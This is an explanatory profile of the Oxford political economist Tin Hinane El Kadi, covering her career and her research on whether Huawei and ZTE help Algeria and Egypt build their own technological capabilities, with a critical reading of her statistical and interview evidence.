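# Tin Hinane El Kadi: career and research on Chinese technology firms in North Africa

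## Who is Tin Hinane El Kadi, and what posts has she held?

Tin Hinane El Kadi is a political economist at the University of Oxford. She studies how Chinese technology companies affect the economies of developing countries where they build telephone and internet networks. Most of her research is about two of these companies, Huawei and ZTE, in Algeria and Egypt. She worked for Huawei in Algiers in the mid-2010s and later wrote her doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE) on the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of China's programme to build infrastructure abroad.

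El Kadi is now Departmental Lecturer in Technology and International Development. According to *Tinhinan El Kadi*, her staff profile at the Oxford Department of International Development (ODID), she is also a research associate at the Technology and Industrialisation for Development Centre (TIDE), which Amir Lebdioui directs (ODID, 2026). She was previously a postdoctoral researcher at the centre, working on industrial policy and on how low-carbon industries acquire technology and skills.

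The department gives no dates for either post, but she reached Oxford before finishing at the LSE. The university's events calendar (Oxford Talks, *Tin Hinane El Kadi*) lists her at TIDE for a panel on artificial intelligence and nature on 21 May 2025. It also links to a profile on the centre's site with the date 15 January 2025 in its web address, so she had probably arrived by then. Her doctoral thesis, *Woven Networks*, is dated November 2025 (El Kadi, 2025).

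### Education, Huawei and the LSE

El Kadi took a BA in Politics at SOAS, University of London, and an MSc in Development Studies at the LSE. The LSE lists both degrees without years. She did the master's on a Chevening scholarship, which the British government awards to students from abroad. In her thesis, she writes that scholarships paid for her whole university education, and she thanks Abdelmadjid Kerrar for encouraging her, from her undergraduate years onward, to take an interest in China and learn Mandarin. She studied Chinese development under Jude Howell at the LSE.

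The Huawei job, which El Kadi dates to 2015 and 2016, is the only early post with dates given. In a journal article, *Unpacking China's Digital Ascent in the Global South*, El Kadi (2025) writes that she worked in Huawei's North Africa office in Algiers, whose regional headquarters is in Egypt. She gives no job title in either text. She writes that she saw firsthand how the company trained local employees and how Chinese and non-Chinese staff got along. The contacts she made there later helped her find people to interview.

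It is less certain whether she took the job before or after her master's degree. According to an early Chatham House author biography, *Tin Hinane El Kadi*, she worked at "a leading Chinese ICT [information and communications technology] firm in Algiers" before joining the LSE. The natural reading is that she went from SOAS to Huawei and then to the master's course. But the biography describes her as a member of an LSE research team, so "joining" may refer to that job, and the master's degree could have come first.

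Between Huawei and her doctorate, El Kadi worked on two LSE research projects. One was about the political economy of innovations that depend on data. The other was about how richer and poorer countries produce knowledge, and what this means for developing countries' place in the global knowledge economy. By then she was also writing opinion pieces for the *Review of African Political Economy* and the Maghreb edition of the *Huffington Post*.

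No public profile gives the year she began her doctorate, but she had started by autumn 2021, when she went to Algeria and Egypt for the first six months of fieldwork. James Putzel and Laura Mann, both of the LSE's Department of International Development, supervised her thesis, in which she asks whether Chinese digital firms help or hinder host countries in building their own technological capabilities. She had an LSE studentship and additional fieldwork funding from the department. She also taught a course on ICT and socio-economic development with Shirin Madon, another LSE academic.

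During her fieldwork, El Kadi was based at CEDEJ, a French research centre in Cairo, and Les Glycines, a diocesan study centre in Algeria. She interviewed in Arabic, French and English. Chatham House's early biography describes her Mandarin as advanced, but she writes that her Chinese interviewees spoke English more fluently than she spoke Chinese. The language was still useful for introductions, and she thinks it made her more credible as a young researcher.

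### Chatham House, the Algerian institute and other affiliations

El Kadi is a former associate fellow of the Middle East and North Africa Programme at Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute. Chatham House now labels her a "Former Associate Fellow" beside *The Promise and Peril of the Digital Silk Road*, a comment piece that El Kadi (2019) wrote for it. The label describes her current status, so it doesn't show that she already held the fellowship in 2019. Many profiles still describe her as a current fellow, including LSE's and *Tin Hinane El Kadi*, from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank for which she has written. The Carnegie profile dates from her time as a doctoral student.

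Chatham House does not publish start or end dates for her fellowship, but she held it for at least nine months, from June 2022 to March 2023. In a June 2022 podcast transcript, Atlantic Council's *Episode 5 Show Notes and Transcript* (2022), the host introduces her as an associate fellow. She also signed Chatham House's *Why was Algeria’s Hirak movement defeated*, dated 1 March 2023, as an associate fellow. Oxford's ODID mentions Chatham House only as an organisation for which she has consulted.

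The podcast is also the best evidence for her role at the Institute for Social Science Research on Algeria (ISSRA). The episode's web page, Atlantic Council's *Chinese Tech in North Africa*, lists her as the institute's co-founder and co-director. The same page gives her the title "Dr.", more than three years before the date on her thesis. Her profiles do not name the institute's other founders, give a founding year, or describe its work beyond what its name indicates. ODID does not mention the institute. It is unclear whether she still directs it.

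She used the ISSRA affiliation when writing about Algerian politics, her second subject alongside Chinese firms. In *No Freedom, No Development*, a chapter for a Mediterranean yearbook, El-Kadi (2022) examined Algeria three years after the start of the Hirak, the 2019 mass protest movement that brought down President Abdelaziz Bouteflika. She argued that the regime had held a series of votes to rebuild a civilian front, and that Algerians had responded by staying at home. Turnout was 39 per cent in the December 2019 presidential election and about 30 per cent in the June 2021 legislative election. Private investment had almost stopped because businesspeople feared an anti-corruption campaign in which supporters of the protests had also been jailed.

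Her explanation relies on the economist Mushtaq Khan's idea of a weak political settlement, in which rival factions divide power and the one in office has only a narrow base in society. Its leaders have little reason to risk reforms that take years to bring benefits, and the state struggles to carry out those it announces. She called for industrial policies that would draw investment into higher-value sectors, but doubted that the government had the cohesion, capacity or will to adopt them. In her thesis, she also argues that a country's gains from foreign technology depend partly on who holds power there.

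In her 2023 Chatham House essay, El Kadi was more critical of the protesters. She attributed their defeat to repression and the regime's resilience, but also to the movement's failure to produce leaders who could negotiate a transition. She still expected another Hirak unless the authorities opened a real dialogue.

According to ODID, her consulting clients include the World Bank, the German development agency GIZ, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (a German political foundation) and the Carnegie Endowment. LSE also lists the Real Instituto Elcano, a Spanish think tank. ODID says she has advised governments too, but doesn't name them. She sits on the editorial boards of *Global China Pulse*, a journal about China's activity abroad, and of the European Institute of the Mediterranean in Barcelona, which published the yearbook. She is a member of the Second Cold War Observatory, a group of scholars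 who study the rivalry between the United States and China.

Other collaborations have been for single publications. The 2025 article on Huawei appeared in a special issue of the journal *Global Policy* on digital authoritarianism. The issue came out of a joint project of T.wai (an Italian institute for international affairs), the University of Turin and LSE IDEAS (the LSE's foreign-policy think tank). An Italian foundation, Compagnia di San Paolo, paid for open access. *Tin Hinane El Kadi*, from Oxford's Global Economic Governance Programme, is an interview El Kadi gave while still a doctoral student. It is part of a series, led by Folashade Soule, on how African governments negotiate digital partnerships.

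Her name is spelled several ways, and a catalogue search that treats each spelling as a separate author will split her publications. She signed the *Global Policy* article "Tin Hinane El Kadi" and the thesis "Tin-Hinane El Kadi", both in 2025. Her Oxford department uses "Tinhinan El Kadi", the Mediterranean yearbook has "Tin Hinane El-Kadi", and the podcast transcript has "Tin-Hinan El-Kadi" among other versions.

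### The Digital Silk Road and the companies that build it

The Belt and Road Initiative (BRI), launched in 2013, is China's programme to finance and build infrastructure abroad, best known for its ports, railways and roads. El Kadi noted in her Chatham House comment that every country in North Africa had signed up by June 2019.

The Digital Silk Road is the digital part of the BRI. The Chinese government announced it in a 2015 white paper, and its 2016 five-year plan included the aim of an "online Silk Road" with the Arab countries. Its physical side consists of fibre-optic cables, mobile networks, data centres (buildings full of servers that store and process data) and "smart cities", where sensors and software help run public services. The term also covers Chinese apps, online shops and BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. After the Covid-19 pandemic held up many large BRI projects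 and worries grew about borrowers' debts, policy circles in Beijing came to prefer cheaper projects, including digital ones.

The boundaries of the Digital Silk Road are hard to establish because it has no single treaty or budget and works through non-binding memoranda and policy guidelines. El Kadi told the Atlantic Council's podcast that virtually every Chinese project in telecommunications or data now gets the label, much as the Belt and Road Initiative became a new brand for Chinese investment in general. In her thesis, she cites scholars who regard it as a political slogan that companies and agencies inside China have adopted for their own ends. She therefore uses a deliberately broad definition that covers any Chinese-built digital project abroad since 2015. This definition is practical, but it can include projects that no one in Beijing planned, so her use of the term does not by itself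 establish a state strategy.

Huawei and ZTE supply the hardware and software for telecommunications networks. El Kadi divides the business of such equipment makers into three parts.

- Consumer goods are the most visible part, and include phones, tablets, laptops and watches.
- Carrier infrastructure is what telephone companies buy, such as 4G and 5G equipment, optical fibre and the machines that direct traffic through a network. Ericsson, Nokia and Cisco are the main Western rivals here.
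- Enterprise business means private networks, cloud computing and security systems for companies and governments. Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete for this work as well.

Huawei and ZTE also compete with each other. When Huawei entered Africa in the late 1990s, its bids were up to 15 per cent below those of Western companies; ZTE, which is partly state-owned, then offered prices 30 to 40 per cent lower. El Kadi told the Atlantic Council that Huawei is on average 10 to 30 per cent cheaper than its Western competitors. In the Oxford interview, she put the difference at about 30 per cent but said it depends heavily on the type of equipment. Huawei is often credited with 70 per cent of Africa's 4G networks. Some experts dispute this estimate, but El Kadi thinks it is probably not far off.

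Huawei and ZTE compete on financing as well as price. When a national operator wants to move from 3G to 4G but cannot afford the equipment, either firm can propose to design the network, supply and install the equipment, and arrange a loan, usually from one of two state-owned banks, the China Development Bank or the Export-Import Bank of China. The borrower must spend the money through Chinese contractors, but the banks do not ask for economic or political reforms in return for credit, as Western lenders often do. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University counted more than 70 loan-backed projects involving Huawei in Africa between 2000 and 2019. El Kadi quotes an employee of Alcatel-Lucent, a former French-American competitor, on what this financing meant for rivals: "if we die, it will be at the hands of China Development Bank".

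El Kadi's central term is technological upgrading, a country's move from simple, low-value work to work that needs more skill and the country's own technology. A newly purchased 5G network gives an operator's customers faster internet on the day it opens, but upgrading occurs only if local engineers and companies come to do more of the difficult work themselves, for example by designing parts of the next network or making equipment for it.

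El Kadi takes the idea from heterodox development economics, whose proponents doubt that free trade and open markets are enough to make poor countries richer. They describe a sequence in which firms start with borrowed technology, build ties with local suppliers and customers, become more productive through practice, and eventually use what they have learned to make better products. South Korea and Taiwan are the classic cases. In their view, much of the responsibility lies with the host country, because the result depends on its government's policies and its firms' ability to absorb what the foreigners know.

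Equipment makers are a good test of the theory because they build infrastructure, manufacture devices and write software, and each activity could in principle involve local suppliers, technicians and universities. Online platforms such as Alibaba offer fewer such opportunities, and had only a small presence in North Africa when El Kadi did her fieldwork.

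## What did her doctoral research ask, and what did it find about internet access?

In her thesis, El Kadi asks whether Chinese "digital capital" helps developing countries upgrade or holds them back. By this she mainly means companies and the technology, money and training they bring. She gives one chapter each to internet access, technology transfer and control over data. In her abstract, she calls the Chinese firms' contribution to upgrading "at best mixed". The firms have helped more people get online and now appoint more local managers, but have done little to make local technology companies more capable.

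Her framework combines heterodox development economics with technopolitics. Heterodox economists can trace how a country acquires technology and learns to use it, but El Kadi thinks they have usually treated infrastructure as politically neutral, as if it didn't matter who built a network or whose standards it followed. The historian Gabrielle Hecht coined the term "technopolitics" for the use of technical design to pursue political aims. One example in the thesis is electricity networks, which developed differently in London and Berlin for political reasons. Britain left the industry to many small private companies, while the German state coordinated planning and investment.

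El Kadi is less explicit about what technopolitics lacks. Her argument implies that it can show whose standards a network uses, but not whether local firms become more productive by working on the network, which she needs the economists' tools to assess.

She defines "standards" broadly, to include operating routines, training courses and professional certificates as well as technical specifications. This lets her analyse routers and university courses together, but it also makes her claim that Chinese firms spread their standards hard to disprove, since almost any large equipment sale brings some routines and training with it.

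### Two countries and 107 interviews

El Kadi compares Algeria and Egypt and, within each country, compares Huawei and ZTE with other foreign technology firms. Both countries are major markets for Chinese companies, but they run their economies differently. Oil and gas bring in 95 per cent of Algeria's export revenue, and the state restricts foreign investment and pays for telecommunications infrastructure from public funds. Egypt is more open to foreign capital. She studied only two countries because her time and money were limited.

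El Kadi includes Ericsson, Nokia and Cisco to avoid what other scholars have called "Chinese exceptionalism", the assumption that Chinese companies behave unlike any others. A researcher who speaks only to Huawei's people cannot tell whether a practice is specific to Huawei or normal in the industry. She criticizes Agbebi's research on Huawei in Nigeria for this reason, saying it relied entirely on the company's current and former employees and trainees.

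She carried out her interviews between October 2021 and October 2024, and gives this breakdown:

| Interviewees | Number |
|---|---|
| Current and former Huawei and ZTE engineers and managers | 28 |
| Students and instructors on Huawei and ZTE training programmes | 19 |
| Technology experts and researchers | 18 |
| Local subcontractors, suppliers and customers of Huawei and ZTE | 17 |
| Engineers and managers at Ericsson, Nokia and Cisco | 17 |
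| Policymakers | 8 |
| **Total** | **107** |

The full list in her appendix has 106 entries, with one fewer student or instructor. A bigger discrepancy is that only 11 of the 17 people counted as Western competitors worked for Ericsson, Nokia or Cisco. The others were three people from the French operator Orange's innovation lab, two from foreign technology incubators and a Microsoft engineer. Of the 11, five were in Algeria and four in Egypt, and the appendix gives no country for the other two. Her direct evidence about how Western equipment makers behave in each country therefore comes from about five of their employees. Some local subcontractors also described projects led by Ericsson and Nokia.

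El Kadi also cites 107 interviews from 2021 to 2024 in her *Global Policy* article. The two works almost certainly use the same interviews, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Many interviewees were wary, most often because they suspected she was gathering information for a technology company or an intelligence service. Some company representatives said little beyond their companies' public-relations lines. She could record conversations in Algeria but had to rely on written notes in Egypt. Because both governments are repressive, she kept all her sources anonymous, which makes it hard for other researchers to check her account.

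Her Huawei contacts gave her access to what she calls "typically insular networks" of engineers and managers, especially in Algeria. But they could have biased the sample, because former colleagues may recommend people who share their opinion of the company. El Kadi acknowledges that finding interviewees through other interviewees can skew a sample, and says she tried to offset this by interviewing many people from different backgrounds and approaching strangers on LinkedIn. However, her methods chapter presents the Huawei job only as an advantage and does not discuss how it might have affected her judgement.

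There is little sign that her old job made her lenient, since she concludes that Huawei, like its Western rivals, has made it harder for local firms to grow. Her tone is less even-handed about Western governments, and at one point she dismisses warnings about working with China as "Western-driven propaganda". This may reflect her politics more than her old job, but both are relevant when reading her work.

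### Why Chinese firms might bring more people online

El Kadi hypothesizes that joining the BRI helps a country get more people online by giving it easier access to Chinese loans and cheap equipment. Chinese competition may also lower prices for operators that buy from Ericsson or Nokia, because those companies have to reduce their bids. She cites a warning from GSMA, the mobile operators' lobby group, that banning Chinese suppliers from Europe's 5G networks would add US$62 billion to their cost and delay them by 18 months.

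The industry calls Huawei's and ZTE's packages of equipment and credit "EPC + F", short for engineering, procurement and construction, plus finance. China's state policy banks can lend cheaply because they borrow on the domestic bond market at the same rate as the government and receive subsidised funding from the central bank.

In 2018, Huawei brokered a US$200 million loan to help Telecom Egypt pay for its 4G network. The money came from the Bank of China, a commercial bank, and Sinosure, the state export-credit insurer, was also involved. Telecom Egypt's chief executive at the time, Ahmed El Beheiry, said the company had wanted long-term finance at the lowest possible cost, with repayments that suited its cash flow. He added that the deal would allow Huawei to expand in Egypt.

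Western suppliers find such offers hard to match. El Kadi writes that Ericsson and Nokia lack the capital to finance their customers, and that international agreements limit Western donors and lenders in tying their money to contracts for companies from their own countries. IEMed (2025), a Barcelona institute, also cites the Telecom Egypt loan and argues that such packages can speed up digital development where capital is scarce.

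### The statistical study

To test her hypothesis, El Kadi compiled data from 2008 to 2022 on 132 countries, of which 104 were BRI members and 28 were not. She measured internet access as the percentage of the population online, using World Bank figures.

A direct comparison of the two groups would be misleading because non-member countries are richer on average. Over the whole period, an average of 66.3 per cent of people in non-member countries were online, against 49.5 per cent in member countries. El Kadi therefore used difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes over time. If access rises by 15 percentage points in a country after it joins, and by 12 points over the same years in similar countries that stay out, the estimated effect of membership is 3 points. This estimate is valid only if access would have risen by the same amount in both groups had no country joined.

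In simplified form, her model is:

Internet access next year = effect of membership + control variables + country effect + year effect + error

The country effect accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as geography, and the year effect for anything that changes access everywhere at once. She also controls for income per person, urbanisation, foreign investment, education spending and the price of internet and mobile services. She uses the following year's internet access because a network takes time to build after a government signs up.

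She also gives more weight to non-members that resemble members. A separate model uses a country's income, urbanisation and other characteristics to estimate *p*, the probability that it would join. She then weights each non-member by *p*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose there are only two non-members. Country A has an 80 per cent probability of joining, so its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Country B has a 20 per cent probability, so its weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If access rises by 12 points in A and 4 points in B, the simple average is 8, but the weighted average is about 11.5. If access rises by 15 points among members, the estimated effect of joining is 7 points using the simple average and about 3.5 using the weighted one. The weights matter because access can't grow much in a rich country where nearly everyone is already online, so almost any developing country would look successful by comparison.

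El Kadi estimates that membership raises internet access by 2.82 percentage points. In a country of 50 million people, that would be about 1.4 million more people online. The result is statistically significant at the 0.1 per cent level, meaning that an estimate this large would be very unlikely if membership had no effect.

Ho, Narins and Song had used the same method in 2023 and also found that internet use and phone and broadband subscriptions grew faster in BRI countries. They lacked sufficient data on prices, which El Kadi adds so that she does not credit China with a general fall in the cost of getting online. But Chinese equipment is supposed to bring people online partly by making service cheaper, so holding prices constant may remove part of the effect she wants to measure.

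### How strong is the evidence?

The most reassuring of El Kadi's several checks is a year-by-year comparison. She found no significant difference in trends between members and non-members in the five years before the members joined. The gains became statistically significant from the second year after they joined.

She also varied the time lag. The estimate was 3.135 points with internet access measured in the same year and 2.620 with a two-year lag, and she takes the similarity as a sign that the finding is robust. But if new networks caused the gains, the estimate should probably grow once there has been time to build them, especially as her year-by-year results show the gains starting in year two. Instead, it is largest with no lag. The differences are small and may be noise, but they do not support her explanation.

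Two further checks dealt with overlap among the control variables and with the quality of telecommunications regulation. In the text of the thesis, El Kadi reports a coefficient of 2.426 for both. Two different models are unlikely to produce the same coefficient to three decimal places, so one of the figures may be a copying error. Either way, the estimate remains positive.

The main limitation she states is that BRI membership does not fully capture what Chinese companies do in a country's telecommunications sector. She would have preferred annual figures for Chinese investment, contracts and loans, but these are mostly unavailable or inconsistent. She decided against using membership of the Digital Silk Road because only 32 countries had signed a specific agreement to join it by 2023, and many that had not signed also had substantial Chinese digital projects. In defence of her measure,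 she notes that BRI countries received 82 per cent of China's overseas development finance between 2000 and 2021. This is weaker support than it seems, because BRI countries also make up 79 per cent of her sample.

Algeria is an example of the problem. El Kadi lists it as joining in 2018, but she had worked for Huawei there in 2015. In 2018 the Algerian authorities were also making internet access a priority, because income from oil and gas had fallen. China, the government's own plans or both could therefore have contributed to a rise in access after that year. Year effects cannot separate the two, because they only remove changes common to all countries.

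Many countries signed up after the Chinese lending boom had passed, which raises another doubt. Well over half of the 104 members joined in 2017 or 2018, but Chinese loan commitments to Africa fell from nearly US$30 billion in 2016 to about US$10 billion in 2017. Two of the 104, Honduras and Jordan, joined in 2023, after her data end.

The comparison group is small too. Fifteen of the 28 non-members are rich countries such as Germany, Japan and the United States. Because countries that resemble members get more weight, the result depends heavily on the other 13, which include Brazil, India, Burkina Faso and Bhutan. Unusually fast or slow growth in a few of these could change the estimate. El Kadi does not report a test that leaves out one country at a time, which would have shown how much the estimate depends on any single country.

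The study is fairly good evidence that internet access grew somewhat faster in countries that joined the BRI, but weaker evidence that Chinese-built networks were the reason. El Kadi's claim that the method can "establish the causal relationship" seems too strong, because membership is only loosely related to Chinese construction.

### Algeria's fibre contract and lock-in

El Kadi's case study of Algeria describes how the state-owned operator Algérie Télécom hired Huawei and ZTE in 2020 to bring optical fibre directly into homes. The operator did not hold a public tender, relying on a clause in its procurement rules that permits direct contracts in certain circumstances. It defended the choice by citing the two companies' leading market positions. Huawei had already run a trial in Sidi Abdallah, a technology district of Algiers, with speeds of up to one gigabit per second.

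The number of connected households rose from 53,000 in November 2020 to 1.5 million in November 2023. El Kadi points out that growth looks fast partly because Algeria started with so few connections, and that only about a quarter of households with internet access had fibre. The network expanded quickly under the Chinese contract, but the case cannot show whether another supplier would have been slower.

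People she interviewed, including representatives of Algérie Télécom, said compatibility was a major reason for the choice. Huawei and ZTE equipment was already throughout the network, and staff knew how to use it. Cost also mattered. A fixed broadband connection cost 3.9 per cent of average national income per person, nearly double the 2 per cent that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, considers affordable.

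El Kadi argues that these advantages also produce lock-in. Each purchase from the same supplier makes the next one more convenient, because new equipment works with the old and engineers need less retraining. Over time, even a rival with a better product at a lower price has to make up for the cost of replacing everything connected to the old product.

Her main example is Huawei's built-in system for finding faults in fibre cables. Engineers traditionally used separate, expensive testing equipment to locate a break. Huawei put this function into the terminal at the operator's end of the line, so staff can find faults remotely. El Kadi cites maintenance savings of 30 to 40 per cent and repairs that take minutes instead of hours. These figures come from a 2013 publication, not from measurements of the Algerian network.

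The system depends on Huawei's software and hardware. An Ericsson engineer told El Kadi that an operator that used Ericsson equipment in part of its network would lose the monitoring function: "We can't just swap out one piece for another." The engineer works for a competitor and so has an interest in criticising Huawei. El Kadi adds that Ericsson, Nokia and Cisco also build systems that work poorly with other companies' equipment.

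This example makes lock-in plausible, but she does not show how severe it is, because she calls the cost of switching prohibitive without estimating it. Algérie Télécom also gave the project to two competing suppliers, so the company may retain some bargaining power even if it cannot easily mix their equipment on the same line.

Local companies lost the chance to be main contractors. One manager told her that even when Algeria holds tenders, the technical requirements are often higher than the project needs, so only multinationals can win. Local firms then work as subcontractors or provide minor services. Other interviewees described similar exclusion from projects led by Ericsson and Nokia, which suggests that the problem lies partly in how Algeria buys its networks.

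## Do Algeria and Egypt learn from Huawei and ZTE?

El Kadi's best-known finding is that Huawei and ZTE train many people in Algeria and Egypt but pass on little that helps local companies build their own technology. Trainees learn to install, run and repair the two firms' products, but rarely to design or make them.

El Kadi has softened her wording of this finding since she first published it in 2022. *How Huawei's Localization in North Africa Delivered Mixed Returns* (2022) concluded that Huawei had improved its image without "meaningful capacity building" and that its senior posts were closed to local people. *Learning along the Digital Silk Road?* (2024), which draws on over 70 interviews, found that the two firms "created no meaningful learning opportunities" that would help local organisations upgrade. Her later thesis describes these opportunities as "limited" and adds that local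 staff were gaining management experience. In her *Global Policy* article, which cites 107 interviews, El Kadi still finds that the training contributed little to technology transfer, but she mainly asks why both governments welcome Huawei anyway.

In the thesis, she looks for spillovers through three channels:

- Local firms in the same industry can gain when engineers leave a multinational to join them, or to start companies of their own.
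- Suppliers and customers can learn by working with the multinational, for example by making parts for it or running a network it has sold them.
- Universities can gain from its courses, equipment and research.

### Engineers who change jobs

Huawei has about 1,000 workers in Egypt and half as many in Algeria, and about 70 per cent of them are local. ZTE has about 200 direct employees in Algeria and another 500 on outsourced contracts. New recruits at both companies take training courses, then sit compulsory tests throughout their careers. When El Kadi asked staff to grade their training from 1 to 5, most answers were close to 4.

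Few of these people take their skills to local companies. About 80 per cent of the local staff she asked said they would join a foreign competitor or move abroad if they left. Most local firms cannot match multinationals' salaries. Officials in both countries also complained that technology companies in Europe and the United States were hiring away locally trained engineers.

There were some exceptions. A few engineers had become senior managers at large telephone companies such as Mobilis in Algeria, and others had moved to smaller organisations to escape the long hours. Some had founded subcontracting firms and said Chinese working methods helped them run their businesses.

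The 80 per cent figure describes people's intentions, not their moves. A stronger test would follow everyone hired in a given year and record where they worked five or ten years later.

The evidence on management experience is also thin. El Kadi writes that, as wages rise in China, both companies are appointing more local middle managers and some senior ones, but she gives no numbers. During her fieldwork, Chinese nationals ran Huawei and ZTE in both countries, while local people ran Ericsson, Nokia and Cisco. She had already reported the subcontractors' comments in 2024, and the thesis repeats the earlier figures on staff numbers, training grades and career plans. Her change of emphasis therefore seems to come as much from reinterpreting her material as from new evidence. She acknowledges that her project was too short to measure the long-term effect.

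### Suppliers and customers

Huawei and ZTE hire local subcontractors to lay cables and put up towers, and buy services such as logistics from other local firms. The firms El Kadi interviewed had often worked with them for years and saw no notable difference between Chinese and other foreign equipment makers. The equipment makers all trained their partners, mostly in health and safety. The technical training covered how to install, maintain and repair particular products. Most components in the Chinese-built networks came from China, and Western equipment makers also imported most of theirs.

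Sales contracts usually require the equipment maker to teach the telephone company how to operate and maintain what it has bought. Local engineers at Huawei and ZTE told El Kadi that they deliberately gave customers as little detail as possible. A ZTE engineer in Algiers guessed that customers received "just about 50 or 60 per cent of information", which kept them dependent on ZTE for maintenance. Customers said that the manuals often came only in Mandarin. The engineers' accounts are some of her best evidence of deliberate withholding, because the engineers had no obvious reason to make their employers look bad.

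Earlier research on Chinese companies in Ghana put much of the blame for limited learning on local firms, which lacked the skills to absorb the companies' knowledge. But the subcontractors in El Kadi's thesis said they could have handled more advanced training than they received. This was their own assessment, however, and elsewhere she describes most small and medium-sized Algerian technology firms as short of capital, modern equipment and expertise.

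### Huawei's academies and certificates

Huawei works with universities much more than ZTE does. After a 2021 agreement with Algeria's higher education ministry, it set up five laboratories at Algerian universities, and it says it trains more than 3,000 young Algerians a year. It launched its first academies in Egypt in 2013. A 2019 agreement with three Egyptian ministries set targets of 100 academies, 200 trained instructors, 1,200 trained engineers and 4,000 people with certificates. El Kadi reports these targets, but not how far Huawei met them.

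Totals for the whole continent are less reliable. In her thesis, El Kadi writes that Huawei had set up over 200 academies in Africa and trained more than 15,000 students by 2024, but she cites her own 2022 publication. SAIS CARI (2016), a research initiative at Johns Hopkins University, reported that Huawei claimed to train 12,000 African students a year. The two figures may cover different kinds of courses.

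An academy may not last, either. In *How Huawei Succeeds in Africa*, Tugendhat (2020) describes visiting a Huawei laboratory at Strathmore University in Nairobi, where Huawei's branding still covered the walls and chairs. A technician there said the laboratory had operated for barely more than a year.

The academies prepare students for certificates, which show employers that an engineer can work with a particular company's equipment. Cisco's certificates have long been the industry standard. Engineers told El Kadi that Cisco charged US$200 to US$600 for a certificate and Huawei charged US$100 to US$500. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Huawei waived its fees while Cisco halved its own, and many of the students she interviewed chose Huawei. Huawei also gives expensive equipment to universities where many students earn its certificates. It tries to attract independent firms that sell and install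 Cisco equipment by reducing the cost of retraining their staff.

Egyptian graduates of the academies told El Kadi that the teaching was good and would help them find work. She objects that the training ties their skills to one supplier, because Huawei and Cisco routers do similar jobs but use different commands. As more engineers learn Huawei's system, employers have more reason to buy its equipment, which adds to the lock-in she found in Algeria's fibre network. One student noticed that most of the equipment at a large Algerian state company had changed to Huawei's between a first-year and a final-year internship, though Huawei's prices or credit, rather than its certificates, could have caused the change.

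She probably overstates how hard it is to use these skills elsewhere. Both companies' courses cover network configuration, routing and security. Two lecturers and a reseller told Tugendhat that Huawei could retrain Cisco technicians because the technologies were so similar. That similarity should also make it easier for engineers to move from Huawei to Cisco. Algerian universities also try not to teach only one company's system, according to a head of department El Kadi interviewed.

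### The Algiers phone factory

Under government pressure, Huawei opened its first African phone factory in January 2019 with an Algerian partner, AFGO-Tech, in Oued Smar, an industrial district of Algiers. Algeria's oil income had fallen after 2014, and in 2018 the state banned imports of 900 products, including mobile phones, to save foreign currency. Samsung had already announced an Algerian plant with a capacity of 1.5 million phones a year. El Kadi writes that Huawei followed because it feared losing customers to Samsung.

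The factory started with about 40 workers and grew to about 140. Its capacity rose from 15,000 phones a month to 30,000, about a quarter of Samsung's. Some of El Kadi's figures are inconsistent. She gives the number of engineers who trained in China as 12 in the Carnegie and *Global Policy* papers, but as 18 in the 2024 article and the thesis. In the thesis, she also quotes a line manager who said output reached 2,800 phones a day. At that rate the factory would have made 30,000 phones in 11 days, so 2,800 may have been a peak.

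At Huawei's opening ceremony, its representatives promised to transfer advanced technology and production skills. In practice, the workers assembled kits made in China. The line manager told El Kadi that the components, the boxes and the sealing tape were all imported. The Algerian "suppliers" imported Chinese parts. A Huawei manager said the company had planned to raise the local share to 40 per cent by buying batteries and chargers in Algeria, but had struggled to find suitable firms.

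Huawei's share of the Algerian phone market rose from about 6 per cent in December 2018 to a peak of 12.3 per cent in August 2020, and the company overtook Condor, an Algerian brand. Condor was one of the few local firms that El Kadi credits with making sophisticated components, so Huawei's success may have weakened a company that was already upgrading.

The Algerian government eventually criticised manufacturers from several countries for this kind of assembly, which it called "disguised import", and banned the kits. The Huawei factory stopped work in January 2021 and laid off its staff. Its assembly lines were still idle when El Kadi wrote her *Global Policy* article in 2025.

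This is her clearest case, because the factory imported even its packing tape and so gave local suppliers almost nothing to learn from. But it ran for only two years, which left little time to develop suppliers. She also doesn't report where the engineers trained in China went next, so they may have taken useful skills to other Algerian companies.

### The Cairo OpenLab

In 2017, a few months after Egypt adopted a strategy to become a regional centre for digital innovation, Huawei announced an "OpenLab" in Cairo. It was one of eight in the world and the second in Africa, after Johannesburg. The lab occupies 400 square metres in the Smart Village, a technology park, and is meant to help Huawei and local companies develop applications together for businesses and governments.

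Tugendhat suspected from news reports that the Cairo lab had never been built, like Huawei's reported joint innovation centre at the University of Lagos. That suspicion was probably wrong, because El Kadi cites a March 2022 interview with an Egyptian engineer who worked in the lab.

The lab adapts products for public safety, city management, government services and education, and had no plans to develop new technology in areas such as artificial intelligence or sensors. Huawei keeps its advanced research in China and in countries with strong intellectual property protection, such as France, where it opened a research centre in 2020.

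Local software companies could still benefit from adapting products to the Egyptian market. El Kadi does not say how many companies have used the lab or what they have made there, so her evidence shows the limits of the lab's research better than its effect on Egyptian firms.

### Why Huawei shares some skills and guards others

El Kadi argues that Huawei gives each government a version of what it asks for while keeping control of its core technology. Algeria got an assembly plant when it wanted to replace imports, and Egypt got a laboratory because it hoped to become a centre for innovation. Both wanted better-trained graduates, so Huawei opened academies. In return, the company gained political goodwill and a larger market without teaching potential competitors how to make its products.

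She thinks commercial motives and the host governments' plans shaped this strategy more than orders from Beijing did. Huawei, which is nominally private, does far more training than the partly state-owned ZTE. This supports her view, because ZTE might be expected to do more if training were mainly a tool of Chinese diplomacy.

Western companies also protect their technology. Engineers at Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei in Kenya and Nigeria all told Tugendhat that their employers did their research and development in their home countries. Huawei may even be more generous with basic training because it entered the market late and has to win over engineers who already know Cisco. In the 2024 article, El Kadi tentatively suggests that Huawei does more to build skills than its competitors.

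Weak local institutions are also part of the explanation. Egypt's spending on research and development rose from 0.4 per cent of GDP in 2010 to 1.02 per cent in 2022, but was still about half the average for middle-income countries. Universities in both countries lack money and have weak links with industry. El Kadi has no case in which a foreign company shared its core technology freely, so she cannot show how much local firms would have gained if Huawei had been more open.

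### Why other researchers disagree

Motolani Agbebi reached a more favourable conclusion about Huawei in Nigeria, but El Kadi criticises Agbebi's choice of interviewees. Agbebi found from 29 interviews that employees, suppliers and customers had gained skills, and that several trained employees had left for other ventures. Huawei Nigeria also had more than 500 local partners and trained many of them.

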